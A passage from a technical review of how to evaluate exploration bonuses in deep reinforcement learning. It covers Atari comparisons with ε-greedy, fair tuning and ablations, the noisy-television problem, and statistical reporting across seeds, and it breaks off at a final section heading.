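Ali Taïga and colleagues then ran all six agents on 60 games. These are the numbers of games on which each method's average score after 200 million frames was above or below that of ε-greedy:

| Method | Higher | Lower | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy networks | 44 | 16 | 0 |
| RND | 25 | 34 | 1 |
| PixelCNN pseudo-counts | 24 | 33 | 3 |
| ICM | 22 | 36 | 2 |
| CTS pseudo-counts | 18 | 41 | 1 |

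Many of the differences are tiny, so this count is only a rough summary. But some losses are very large. RND scored 2,675 on Chopper Command, where ε-greedy scored 12,578. ICM lowered the score on the racing game Enduro from 2,153 to 32, and CTS scored zero on Elevator Action, where ε-greedy scored 75,946. Bonuses also produced some large gains outside the hard games. On Seaquest, for example, CTS scored 27,028 and ε-greedy scored 16,045.

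Only noisy networks improved scores consistently, but better exploration may not be the only reason. The ε-greedy agent still took 1% of its actions at random late in training, while the noisy-network agent took none. In some games, even a few random actions can lower scores a lot. In *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024), the same trained agent playing Phoenix, a shooting game, scored 94,000 with $\varepsilon = 0.03$, 194,000 with 0.01 and 330,000 with zero.

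In the 2020 study, noisy networks scored 17,580 on Phoenix and ε-greedy scored 6,672. If the ε-greedy agent was still taking random actions when it was scored, some of the gap comes from the mistakes those actions caused. Testing every trained agent with $\varepsilon = 0$ would remove that part of the gap. The comparison between ε-greedy and the bonuses isn't affected, because all of those agents used the same $\varepsilon$.

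### Retuning and longer training

Tuning on Montezuma's Revenge could explain the poor results elsewhere, because a game with so little reward favours settings that explore heavily. To test this, Ali Taïga and colleagues retuned CTS and RND on Pong, Asterix, Seaquest, Q\*bert and Breakout. On Seaquest, the area under CTS's learning curve rose from 120% above ε-greedy's to 140% above. But neither method improved on easy games outside these five, and bonuses still helped on only a few games.

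The new search gave RND the same bonus weight as the old one, 0.00005, so tuning on Montezuma's Revenge can't have been what held RND back on easy games. For both methods, the best weight was the smallest one in the new search, so an even smaller weight might have done better. Setting the weight to zero gives ε-greedy.

Retuning also made the test on Montezuma's Revenge fairer, because that game was no longer used for tuning. Both bonuses still did much better than ε-greedy, so tuning alone does not explain their advantage there.

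The second follow-up extended training to 1 billion frames. Scores kept rising on the easy games, but on the hard ones most agents stopped improving or got worse, with the exception of RND on Montezuma's Revenge. One likely cause is that the bonuses had worn off, a limitation that *Never Give Up* also describes. Ali Taïga and colleagues expect that tuning for 1 billion frames would improve the results, so this experiment shows only that the bonuses don't scale without retuning.

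### How far the result depends on Rainbow

Rainbow's prioritised replay may already provide some of the benefit of an exploration bonus. If the agent reaches a key once in a million steps, it can replay that moment many times and learn from it without a bonus that sends it back to the key. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it by running Rainbow without prioritised replay.

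Older results fit the idea. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) compared bonuses with ε-greedy on 14 Atari games, using plain DQN for both, and the agents with bonuses learned significantly faster. But DQN lacks all three of Rainbow's improvements, so replay is only one possible reason for the different outcome.

A more direct check is to use another learner. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compared PPO with and without the RND bonus on 61 Atari games, using at least five seeds. PPO has no replay buffer and is the algorithm RND was originally paired with. Averaged over games, the probability that RND beat the agent without a bonus was 0.49 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.52). This is good evidence that the average result doesn't depend on Rainbow or its replay buffer.

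Chen and colleagues also show that much of the problem comes from fixing the bonus weight, since no single weight worked well across games. Their method, EIPO, adjusts the weight during training by comparing two policies, one trained on the game's reward alone and one on the reward plus the bonus. When the second policy earns less game reward than the first, EIPO gives game reward more weight. EIPO with the same RND bonus had a 0.65 probability of beating the agent trained without a bonus. A bonus can therefore look useless on average because the agent keeps pursuing it after it has stopped helping.

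The 2020 study also left out parts of RND. According to the 2019 version, the agent used only RND's bonus formula, although the original paper had shown other techniques to be critical to its score. One of these techniques is to estimate the value of the bonus and the reward separately. Yuan and colleagues tested it with several bonuses on a single fixed maze, and agents with separate estimates did much better than agents that added the two rewards together. They also found that almost every bonus failed unless they normalised its size. On DoorKey-8×8, a small MiniGrid task, their version of RND succeeded in 82% of episodes, while earlier work had reported 0%.

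The study therefore measures RND's novelty signal inside Rainbow rather than the complete RND agent. This is a reasonable way to compare signals, since the complete agent's separate value estimates might help the other bonuses too. Someone choosing a complete method also needs a comparison that runs each bonus as its inventors recommend.

Rainbow's settings could also favour noisy networks, because the original Rainbow explored with them and Ali Taïga and colleagues kept its learning settings for every method. A different learning rate might have suited the exploration bonuses better.

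### Later comparisons

*Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (Saade, Kapturowski and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest evidence that the choice of bonus can matter with a powerful learner. The researchers kept the MEME agent fixed and changed its bonus on eight hard Atari games, with six seeds. A purely episodic bonus could not solve Montezuma's Revenge, and RND could not solve Pitfall!. Their own bonus, RECODE, did well on both. It groups similar screens into clusters and counts visits to each cluster over thousands of episodes.

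The 2020 study had found no useful differences on Pitfall!, so the result from Saade and colleagues weakens any claim that the bonus hardly matters outside Montezuma's Revenge. But they compared bonuses with each other, not with ε-greedy. They also used no-ops instead of sticky actions, which made the games easier. RND differed from RECODE in its features as well as its memory, because RND can't use the learned features that the other bonuses shared.

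*Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White, 2026) reports a more recent comparison with Double DQN as the learner. Its method, VBE, adds a bonus to the estimated value of each action instead of to the reward, so the agent can favor an action before trying it. On a 50 × 50 version of the deep-sea task without reward, VBE visited all 1,275 reachable states, while RND largely stopped finding new states after about 300.

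On Atari the differences were much smaller. RND did about as well as VBE on Breakout, Pong and Q\*bert, and none of the agents did well on Private Eye. Wahab and colleagues used three runs of 25 million steps and say that the causes of an agent's performance on Atari are hard to identify. They also left out ε-greedy, so the experiment can't show whether any of the bonuses improved on it.

In the 2020 study, the bonuses did not help on average across Atari at a fixed weight, but they helped a lot on Montezuma's Revenge. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) overstates this result when it summarises the study as suggesting that none of the methods outperforms ε-greedy. The average is a poor guide to a new task with very sparse reward, because rewards in most Atari games are not that sparse.

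### A procedure for a fair comparison

The following steps separate the exploration method from the other likely causes of a gain:

1. **Fix the learner.** Every agent should have the same network, learning algorithm, replay buffer, reward clipping and number of frames. If a method needs an extra part, such as a second value estimate, the other bonus agents should get it too where possible.
2. **Include an agent without a bonus.** The simplest way is to set the bonus weight to zero in the new method's own code. If this agent scores more than the ordinary baseline, something other than the bonus has changed.
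3. **Give every method the same tuning budget.** This includes the baseline, whose $\varepsilon$ and learning rate can matter as much as a bonus weight.
4. **Tune and test on different tasks.** The tuning tasks should include both easy and hard ones. A game where every agent scores zero, or the maximum, is useless for tuning because it can't distinguish good settings from bad ones.
5. **Freeze the settings and run new seeds.** The final scores should not include any run that helped choose the settings.
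6. **Repeat the main comparison with a second learner.** PPO and a DQN variant are a good pair because they use experience so differently.

The third step is easy to get wrong. In the 2020 study, the search on Montezuma's Revenge tried 8 settings for CTS, 25 for PixelCNN and 54 each for ICM and RND. Noisy networks kept their published setting and ε-greedy kept Rainbow's schedule. (The paper's list for RND prints one bonus weight twice and omits the one it selected, so one entry is probably a misprint.)

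Trying more settings raises the best score even if none of them is really better. Suppose that all of a method's settings are equally good, and that the average of five runs varies by chance with a standard deviation of 500 points. The best of $k$ such averages will exceed the true score by about

$$500 \times 1.42 = 710 \quad (k = 8), \qquad 500 \times 2.28 = 1{,}140 \quad (k = 54).$$

The method with 54 settings would gain 430 points from the larger search alone. Testing the chosen settings on new seeds removes this bias, but a larger search can also find settings that really are better, so the search budgets should be equal. In this study, the imbalance strengthens the finding that CTS nearly matched RND, because CTS received less than a sixth of the tuning.

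Using the same bonus weight for every method doesn't tune them equally, because the bonuses have different natural sizes. Wahab and colleagues set the weight to 10 for all their Atari agents, which may be large for one bonus and small for another. Weights can't safely be copied between papers either. Malegaonkar and colleagues point out that E3B's published weight applies to a bonus already divided by its running standard deviation, whereas NovelD's applies to the raw bonus. The evaluator should search a separate range of weights for each method, and if the best value is at the edge, extend the range and search again.

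Tuning can use more frames than the final experiment. If all 54 settings for RND ran five times for 200 million frames, the search took 54 billion frames. A smaller search across four methods might try ten settings for each, with two seeds on three games for 50 million frames per run, for a total of 12 billion frames. Short runs can favour settings that learn fast and then stall, so it is worth running the best two or three settings at full length before choosing.

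### Designing ablations

An *ablation* removes or replaces one part of a method to see how much it contributes. Chen and colleagues' baselines are a good example. They noticed that normalising the game's reward improved RND, so they applied the same normalisation to EIPO and most of its competitors. One baseline reduced the bonus on a fixed schedule, to test whether EIPO was only benefiting from less exploration late in training. EIPO beat it with probability 0.59. Another baseline kept two similar policies but dropped the comparison of their game rewards. It did no better than normalised RND, so EIPO's gain came from that comparison rather than from having a second policy.

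Removing one part at a time can miss parts that do the same job. If either prioritised replay or a bonus is enough to learn from a rare reward, taking away just one of them changes nothing, and both look useless. Testing all four combinations avoids this:

| | Ordinary replay | Prioritised replay |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | $A$ | $B$ |
| Bonus | $C$ | $D$ |

The bonus adds $C - A$ with ordinary replay and $D - B$ with prioritised replay. If $C - A$ is large and $D - B$ is close to zero on the same games, prioritised replay is providing the benefit that the bonus would otherwise provide. If the two differences are about equal, Ali Taïga and colleagues' explanation is wrong.

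Saade and colleagues used this kind of design on DM-HARD-8, a set of eight 3D tasks, to separate the effect of the bonus from that of the features it uses. They tested two bonuses, RECODE and the older one from Never Give Up, each with an older and a newer way of learning features. The newer features improved results with both bonuses, and RECODE did better than the older bonus with either set. Comparing only RECODE with the newer features against the older bonus with the older features would not have shown that the features contributed to the gain.

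Scores alone may not show why an ablated agent fails, so it helps to record what the agent does. On the invisible-path task, Malegaonkar and colleagues counted how often each agent stepped off the path. In the runs that failed without a bonus, the number of falls dropped to zero and the agent waited out all 128 steps. With E3B, the same learners kept taking risks and eventually succeeded on every seed. They were able to learn the task, but without the bonus they had stopped collecting the experience they needed.

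## Checking that the agent explores rather than chases noise

A large exploration bonus doesn't prove that an agent is exploring well, because many bonuses also reward the agent for seeing random images unrelated to the task. High scores can also mislead, since some agents gain points in Montezuma's Revenge by waiting for a key to reappear, and the Hopper robot gets about 1,000 points by standing still. To find out whether an agent explores, an evaluator has to put it near a source of noise and record where it goes.

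### The noisy-television problem

Suppose a maze contains a television showing static. Each pixel is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, and each frame is independent of the last. The best prediction for every pixel is 0.5, so the agent is wrong by 0.5 however long it watches. If the agent's exploration bonus is its prediction error, the bonus for watching the static stays the same, while the bonus for a corridor shrinks as the agent learns what the corridor looks like. The agent eventually gets a larger bonus from watching television than from exploring the maze. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem.

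Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, call the error that remains after unlimited training the noise floor. For a model trained to minimise squared error, it is

$$\text{noise floor}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert s' - \mathbb{E}[s' \mid s,a] \bigr\rVert,$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\mathbb{E}[s' \mid s,a]$ is its average, the best prediction such a model can make. Their method trains a second network to estimate the noise floor and subtracts the estimate from the current error, so static soon pays almost nothing.

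Noise can appear regardless of what the agent does, or the agent can trigger it, for example by pressing a button that changes the picture on a TV. ICM's inverse model helps filter out noise the agent can't influence. But if pressing the button changes the picture, the picture helps the inverse model identify the action, and the noise can get back into the features.

### Uncertainty that more data can remove

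An agent may fail to predict what happens next because it has too little data, or because the outcome is random. More data reduces the first kind of uncertainty, called *epistemic*, but not the second, called *aleatoric*. An exploration bonus should reward only epistemic uncertainty.

Caron and colleagues separate the two with the *expected information gain*:

$$\text{EIG}(s,a) = H\bigl[p(s' \mid s,a)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_\theta\, H\bigl[p(s' \mid s,a,\theta)\bigr].$$

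$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $\theta$ is one possible model of the environment. The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about the next state. The second is the uncertainty it would still have if it knew which model was right.

An agent might have two equally likely models of a door, one predicting that a push will open it and the other that it will stay shut. The agent's overall prediction is 50/50, which is one bit of entropy, but each model is certain and so has zero entropy. The information gain is therefore 1 − 0 = 1 bit. For one pixel of static, both models predict 50/50, so the overall prediction and each model's prediction all have one bit of entropy, and the information gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

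The agent can train several networks separately and measure how much their predictions differ. With enough data, the networks all predict the same distribution for the static.

Caron and colleagues tested this on Mountain Car, with noise that was stronger at high speeds and near the bottom of the valley. While the car moved at random, prediction error and entropy levelled off well above zero, but information gain fell towards zero. They then used each measure as the bonus for an agent that planned ahead with its learned model. Within 1,000 steps, the agent with information gain solved the task in 18 of 20 runs and the agent with entropy in 8. With equally strong noise everywhere, they solved it in 17 and 10 runs respectively.

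A better bonus was not enough without planning. PPO, which does not plan, never solved the task in 1,000 steps when it used the same two bonuses under constant noise.

### Rewarding learning progress

Another way to keep the agent from chasing noise is to reward it for improvements in its predictions, as Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) explains that pure noise then earns no reward because seeing it doesn't make the model better at predicting.

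Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, developed a version called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). One network predicts the next observation. A second network, $g$, predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is the difference:

$$b_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \log \text{MSE}_t,$$

where $\text{MSE}_t$ is the current mean squared error and $g$ predicts the logarithm of the earlier one. For static, both errors are 0.25, so the bonus is zero. If the error for a corridor has halved, the bonus is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Because of the logarithm, halving a tiny error pays as much as halving a large one, so the agent may still spend time on details that hardly matter.

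Hou and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the bonus is at least a constant multiple of the information gain. They describe this as a monotone relationship, but a lower bound doesn't guarantee that information gain rises with the bonus.

Their first experiment used images of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same image, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's bonus fell to about zero for both after roughly 150 training steps. AMA, which estimates the noise and subtracts it, took about 400. EDT, Jiang and colleagues' method based on temporal distance, kept giving the random digits a higher bonus.

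The next experiment measured how many of the 2,176 states in a three-room 3D maze each method reached, using ten seeds. Without noise, EDT reached the most, 1,276. LPM reached the most when one wall showed random pixels (1,434) and when an idle action replaced the view with a random photograph (1,340). LPM's average over the three settings was 1,348, which implies about 1,270 without noise. There is no obvious reason why noise should help LPM, so differences of this size may be mostly chance.

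The clearest comparison is on a version of Mountain Car with continuous actions, where the researchers divided the possible positions and velocities into 100 bins. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra action that froze the car and returned random numbers. The table gives the percentage of bins visited, averaged over five seeds:

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5 | 67.0 |
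| Disagreement between networks | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| EDT | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| EME, another episodic method | 89.2 | 32.5 |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| AMA | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| ICM | 90.9 | 12.8 |

ICM's collapse fits the remote-control explanation, because here the agent triggers the noise itself. LPM lost the least coverage, but four methods beat it without noise. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is also uncertain, since the reported spreads are 14.6 points for LPM and 5.0 for disagreement.

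On Atari, Hou and colleagues added two idle actions that replaced the screen with a random photograph. LPM's score fell by 3.9% on Space Invaders and 4.7% on Up'n Down, and rose by 0.3% on Ms. Pac-Man. EME had the highest score on ordinary Space Invaders, but its score fell to zero when the photographs were added. None of these games is among the seven hard ones with sparse rewards, so the test measures resistance to distraction rather than the ability to find rare rewards. Hou and colleagues also ran LPM on Montezuma's Revenge without added noise, where it started scoring within 20 million steps, while RND needed about 50 million.

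### An alarm the agent never inspects

Count bonuses don't use prediction error, but they can also favour noise. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove this with a machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent's first action is irreversible:

- If it inspects, the machine reports whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark for good.
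- If it plays, the display stays on and shows random symbols, but the agent never gets the report.

From then on, the agent alternately observes the display and the alarm, whichever action it chose. It already knows how likely each symbol is, so it learns nothing by watching them.

Every observation is one of four labels, 0 to 3. A dark display and a silent alarm both give 0, and a ringing alarm gives 1. A label the agent has seen $N$ times before pays $1/\sqrt{N+1}$, so $n$ sightings of one label pay a total of

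$$S(n) = 1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt2} + \dots + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}.$$

Over 64 steps, an agent that inspects sees at most two labels other than 0, one from the report and one from the alarm. Its total bonus is therefore at most

$$S(62) + 2 \approx 16.4.$$

An agent that plays can keep pressing a button that makes the display show only 2s and 3s. It sees 32 of these symbols and at least 30 zeros from the silent alarm. Even if all 32 symbols happen to be the same, it earns at least

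$$S(32) + S(30) \approx 9.9 + 9.6 = 19.5,$$

and with a more even mix it earns about 24. Viteri and colleagues prove that for any run of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises this bonus skips the inspection.

Yet inspecting gives the agent strictly more information than playing. An agent that inspected can simulate the display by tossing coins, and it has its own record of the alarm, so it can reproduce everything a playing agent would have seen. A playing agent can't reproduce the report, because an alarm that has been silent so far might ring later or never ring.

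A bonus for surprising observations has the same problem at every discount factor below 1. Rewarding information gain about the alarm leads the agent to inspect at all of these discount factors and over any fixed number of steps. But a bonus based on beliefs can still reward the agent more for learning less. In another example, the agent can learn four bits at once or only three of them, one at a time. Two bonuses that measure how far beliefs move give more reward for learning the three bits, because the three small changes add up to more than the single large one.

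These results are about policies that maximise the bonus exactly, in environments built to expose the problem. They show that better optimisation won't fix a bonus that rewards the wrong thing, but not how often trained agents fail this way.

### Two failures in MiniHack

Henaff and colleagues found similar problems in ordinary benchmark tasks. The time counter in MiniHack's observations made almost every state look new to NovelD, which failed on 14 of the 16 tasks. The counter is perfectly predictable, so a bonus that counts whole observations can fail even without randomness.

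In the other failure, the version of NovelD that counts messages learned to issue many useless commands, because it received a bonus for each new message in an episode. MiniHack's skill tasks normally offer 78 actions, many of them irrelevant. Trying to pay when there is no shopkeeper, for example, or attacking an empty space produces a message without changing the state of the game.

E3B behaved similarly. Henaff and colleagues suggest that its inverse model keeps the messages because they reveal which action the agent took. No method solved the skill tasks with all 78 actions, so the researchers removed the irrelevant actions for every method. E3B's published scores on these tasks therefore don't show that it can ignore useless actions.

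### Adding a distractor to each platform

Standard tasks on the three platforms rarely expose this weakness. Atari games are deterministic, and sticky actions only delay some of the agent's moves, so they don't create an endless supply of new screens. MuJoCo's physics is also deterministic. In Habitat's scanned houses, the televisions and clocks never change and the trees outside don't move. Henaff and colleagues say that real televisions, clocks and trees would confuse a household robot, but their Habitat experiment didn't test this.

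The Atari test below is the one Hou and colleagues used, and the MuJoCo test adapts their Mountain Car experiment. The Habitat test applies the same idea to a house:

| Platform | Distractor | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | Two extra idle actions that replace the screen with a random photograph for one step | Game score and rooms reached |
| MuJoCo | An extra action that freezes the robot and returns random numbers as its observation | Success rate and positions reached |
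| Habitat | An extra action that replaces the camera images with random ones for one step; in a second test, a wall panel that changes at every step | Coverage in the test houses |

The distractor should leave the task and its main measure unchanged. It also needs a control version in which the action that triggers the noise returns a fixed image or fixed numbers, because an agent that freezes the robot loses time even if the noise doesn't attract it. In the noisy Mountain Car, an agent that chose the extra action at random could waste half its steps. If coverage is much lower with random images than with a fixed one, the agent is probably seeking the noise. An agent without an exploration bonus should also run in both versions.

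The source of the random images also matters. Hou and colleagues used CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 small photographs. In an Atari run of 50 million decisions, an agent that triggers the distractor 1% of the time sees each photograph about eight times, so a global bonus may wear off. Freshly generated static never repeats, but a network may come to treat all static as alike, so it is safer to test both.

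Adding a distractor can reverse the ranking of exploration methods. In *CIG*, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) compared seven exploration bonuses on the same learner, with five seeds. On a MiniGrid task without noise, APT, a bonus that favours varied states, succeeded about twice as often as their own method, CIG. When they added random images that depended on the agent's actions, only CIG and an older bonus based on disagreement between networks still succeeded regularly. The success rates of APT and the other bonuses that don't use a group of networks fell to nearly zero.

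The task also has to be hard enough for noise to make a difference. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) added a noisy region to a 256 × 256 grid and found that the agent still visited every state. Final coverage can't show whether the noise slowed the agent down, but the number of steps it took to reach 50% and 90% coverage would show this.

### What to log beside return

The evaluator should take these measures from the simulator's true state, without showing them to the agent. Counting distinct screens instead would credit the agent with a discovery for every random photograph.

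| Measure | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms reached | Whether the agent gets to new parts of the map | What it does there, such as taking a key |
| Distinct states | How widely it explores within and between rooms | Useful states, if most of the new ones are irrelevant; the total also depends on how finely the log divides states |
| Frames to first reward | How long discovery takes | Whether the agent can find the reward again, or was just lucky |
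| Bonus over time | Whether the agent's own signal fades or jumps | Why it does so |
| Share of steps spent on the distractor | Whether noise attracts the agent | Distractions the evaluator didn't plan |
| How often it takes each action | Useless commands, such as paying nobody | Useless behaviour made up of ordinary moves |

The number of frames to first reward is undefined for runs that never find a reward. Leaving these runs out makes a poor method look fast, so a paper should state how many runs failed and how long those runs lasted.

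In large mazes, how close the agent gets to the goal gives some information even when every run fails. Straight-line distance can mislead, because an ant on the wrong side of a wall may be close to the goal but a long walk from it. Caron and colleagues logged the closest distance along with coverage in two ant mazes. They also added a dense reward to help the ant learn to move, so their coverage figures don't measure the effect of the exploration bonus alone.

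The bonus over time is the hardest of these measures to interpret. It may fall because the agent has learned the environment or because it is staying in one familiar area, and it may hold steady because of noise or continuing discovery. On Montezuma's Revenge, LPM's bonus declined and then jumped at about 20 million steps, when the agent entered a new area. Without the record of states visited, that jump could have looked like a reaction to noise. The log should also contain the raw bonus, because dividing it by a running estimate of its spread can hide a decline.

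A more informative test is to save three small sets of observations before training: familiar places, places the agent is unlikely to reach early, and pure noise. The evaluator computes the bonus on all three at every checkpoint, without training on them. If the bonus depends on actions or on the episode so far, the sets need short recorded sequences instead of single observations. A good bonus falls quickly on the familiar places and the noise, and stays high on the unvisited places until the agent reaches them. If the bonus stays high on the noise after the agent has stopped reaching new states, the agent is probably chasing noise.

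## Analysing results within and across platforms

An agent that ignores noise and reaches new places may still have been lucky, so evaluators have to judge how much they can conclude from a few training runs. This is especially hard for exploration, because one run may find the reward while another with the same settings never does. Results are also hard to compare across platforms because a game score, a robot's return and the fraction of a house mapped have no common unit.

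### Runs that either succeed or fail

On the Corridors task, the episodic bonus had a mean reward of 0.10 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Two runs at 0.85 and three at −0.40 would produce these figures, though no run would be close to 0.10. Henaff and colleagues describe the results as inconsistent across seeds, which is more informative than the mean.

Sparse reward tends to split runs in this way, because a little early luck can decide whether the agent ever finds the reward.

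If a method solves a maze in 30% of its runs, an experiment with five seeds has a 17% chance ($0.7^5$) of no successes and a 16% chance of at least three. So one laboratory could report that the method never works while another reports that it usually does.

The share of successful runs summarises results like these better than the mean. A Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, shows how uncertain that share is after only a few runs. If all $n$ runs succeed, its lower limit at 95% confidence is $n/(n + 3.84)$. Five successes out of five give an interval from 57% to 100%, and no successes out of five give 0% to 43%. With three seeds, the two intervals are 44% to 100% and 0% to 56%, which overlap, so three successes for one method and three failures for another don't settle which is better. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*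 (2026) used 50 seeds per variant, so the interval for a perfect record would be 92.9% to 100%.

Results also vary between runs on simple tasks. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 1,000 DQN agents on Mountain Car. The mean return was about −425, but the most likely return was about −450, and some agents reached −250. On another small task, PuddleWorld, about 5% of DQN runs did very badly. A sample of ten runs would contain none of these failures 60% of the time, and DQN would then look better and more reliable than it is.

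### What the number after ± means

Papers often print a result as a mean ± another number without defining the second number. It may be the *standard deviation* $s$ of the runs, which measures how much they differ. It may be the *standard error*, $s/\sqrt n$, which measures the uncertainty in the mean. Or it may be half the width of a 95% confidence interval,

$$t_{n-1} \times \frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

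where the multiplier $t_{n-1}$ is 4.30 for three runs, 2.26 for ten and close to 1.96 for very many. If three runs have a standard deviation of 0.10, a paper could therefore print ±0.10, ±0.06 or ±0.25 for the same data.

Patterson and colleagues advise against reporting standard errors because they amount to confidence intervals with low confidence. They recommend a confidence interval for judging average performance. When every agent has to work, they recommend a *tolerance interval*, a range that contains a stated share of all possible runs (such as 90%) with a stated confidence. As the number of runs grows, a confidence interval shrinks towards zero width, while a tolerance interval approaches the actual spread in performance across agents.

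The $n$ in these formulas is the number of training runs. An evaluator who tests one trained Habitat agent for 100 episodes learns a lot about that agent, but still has only one run of the method. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns against the same mistake, because only the spread between independent runs can show how many seeds a claim needs.

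### Combining scores from several tasks

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) proposed measures for benchmarks with many tasks and few runs. The measures are based on normalised scores $x_{m,n}$, where $m$ indexes the $M$ tasks and $n$ the $N$ runs.

The *interquartile mean* (IQM) pools all $MN$ scores, discards the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. A *performance profile* shows the share of runs that score above each threshold $\tau$:

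$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau].$$

The *probability of improvement* is the chance that a run of method $X$ beats a run of method $Y$ on the same task, averaged over tasks:

$$P(X > Y) = \frac1M \sum_{m=1}^{M} P(X_m > Y_m).$$

To estimate it, the evaluator compares every run of $X$ with every run of $Y$ and counts a tie as half a win.

Take two methods, A and B, with four runs on each of two tasks. The scores are success rates:

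| Method | Maze | Door |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 |
| B | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 |

Sorted together, A's scores are 0, 0, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The IQM discards the first two and the last two and averages the rest, which gives 0.70. On the maze, A's two good runs beat all of B's runs and its two failures lose to all of them, so A wins 8 of 16 comparisons. On the door, A wins 14 of 16 and ties the other two, which counts as 15 wins. The probability of improvement is therefore $(8/16 + 15/16)/2 \approx 0.72$.

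| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.575 | 0.425 |
| IQM | 0.70 | 0.425 |
| Share of runs above 0.1 | 75% | 100% |
| Share of runs above 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| Probability of beating the other method | 0.72 | 0.28 |

A leads on most of these measures. Its lead is larger on the IQM than on the mean because the IQM discards both of A's failures. Those failures are visible in the performance profile, where B has the larger share of runs above 0.1, although A has the larger share above 0.5. B is the better choice for someone who needs every agent to make some progress in the maze.

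To see how uncertain A's IQM is, the evaluator can use a *stratified bootstrap*:

1. Draw four of A's maze scores at random with replacement, so that a score can appear more than once.
2. Do the same for the door scores, keeping the tasks separate so that each still contributes four.
3. Compute the IQM of the eight scores.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

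For A, this gives an interval from 0.325 to 0.825. In one resample out of 16, all four maze scores are zero and A's IQM falls to 0.40 or less, which is almost always below B's. That is often enough for a 95% interval on the difference between A and B to include zero, so eight runs of each method aren't enough to tell which has the higher IQM.

Agarwal and colleagues tested these intervals by training five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games with a small training budget. With ten runs per game, the intervals were about as reliable as they should be, but with three they were too narrow. On a single task, the bootstrap can fail completely. If all five runs score zero, every resample does too, and the interval has no width. The Wilson interval, which goes up to 43%, better reflects the uncertainty.

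"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean (IQM) over the median because it needs fewer runs. The paper estimates that researchers using the median would need 50 to 100 runs per game. It also reanalyses published results and finds that many claimed improvements were much less certain than they had looked. On the Procgen benchmark, the newer method often had only a 50% to 70% chance of beating the older one.

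The IQM is less suitable for hard exploration tasks. Patterson and colleagues argue that it works best across a collection of environments, where it discards trivial and impossible tasks, but can hide an algorithm's failures within a single environment. On a single maze, a method that fails in a quarter of its runs can have the same IQM as one that never fails, and a method that succeeds in only a quarter of its runs can have an IQM of zero.

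Across Atari games, the IQM may discard scores from the games that test exploration. In the 2020 comparison on one Rainbow agent, RND raised the score on Montezuma's Revenge from 780 to 5,199, or from 0.16 to 1.09 human-normalised. This gain would barely change an IQM over 60 games, because the game supplies only one score in 60 and its low scores were probably in the bottom quarter, which the IQM discards. The hard games therefore need a separate table that lists every run.

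### How many seeds to run

The number of seeds depends on the size of the difference $\Delta$ that the evaluator wants to detect and the standard deviation $\sigma$ between runs. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

$$n \approx 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 16\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many seeds. *What Broke & Why* gives 16 seeds for an improvement of five percentage points and about 100 for an improvement of two points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about five points.

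Results vary much more when each run either succeeds or fails. To distinguish a method that solves a maze in 60% of its runs from one that solves it in 30%, an evaluator needs about 40 seeds for each method. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) explain in *How Many Random Seeds?* how to calculate the number of seeds needed for the t-test and the bootstrap. They warn that a test's error rates can be wrong when the data break its assumptions, as results split between success and failure do for the t-test.

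*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measured how quickly uncertainty shrinks as seeds are added, using 20 seeds for every baseline on eight tasks. The half-width of the 95% interval was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. After that it shrank slowly, and on the hardest tasks it was still about 30% with 20 seeds because some agents never learned a useful policy. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree, so a small spread over three seeds is weak evidence that a method is reliable.

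Patterson and colleagues consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and found that even 30 can be too few when results are heavily skewed. Few laboratories have the compute for 30 runs of a Habitat agent that trains for three days on 32 GPUs. The others can run 30 or more seeds on a task that needs little compute, such as MiniHack's MultiRoom, and five or ten on Habitat, and make a more modest claim about Habitat.

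### Comparing methods fairly with limited runs

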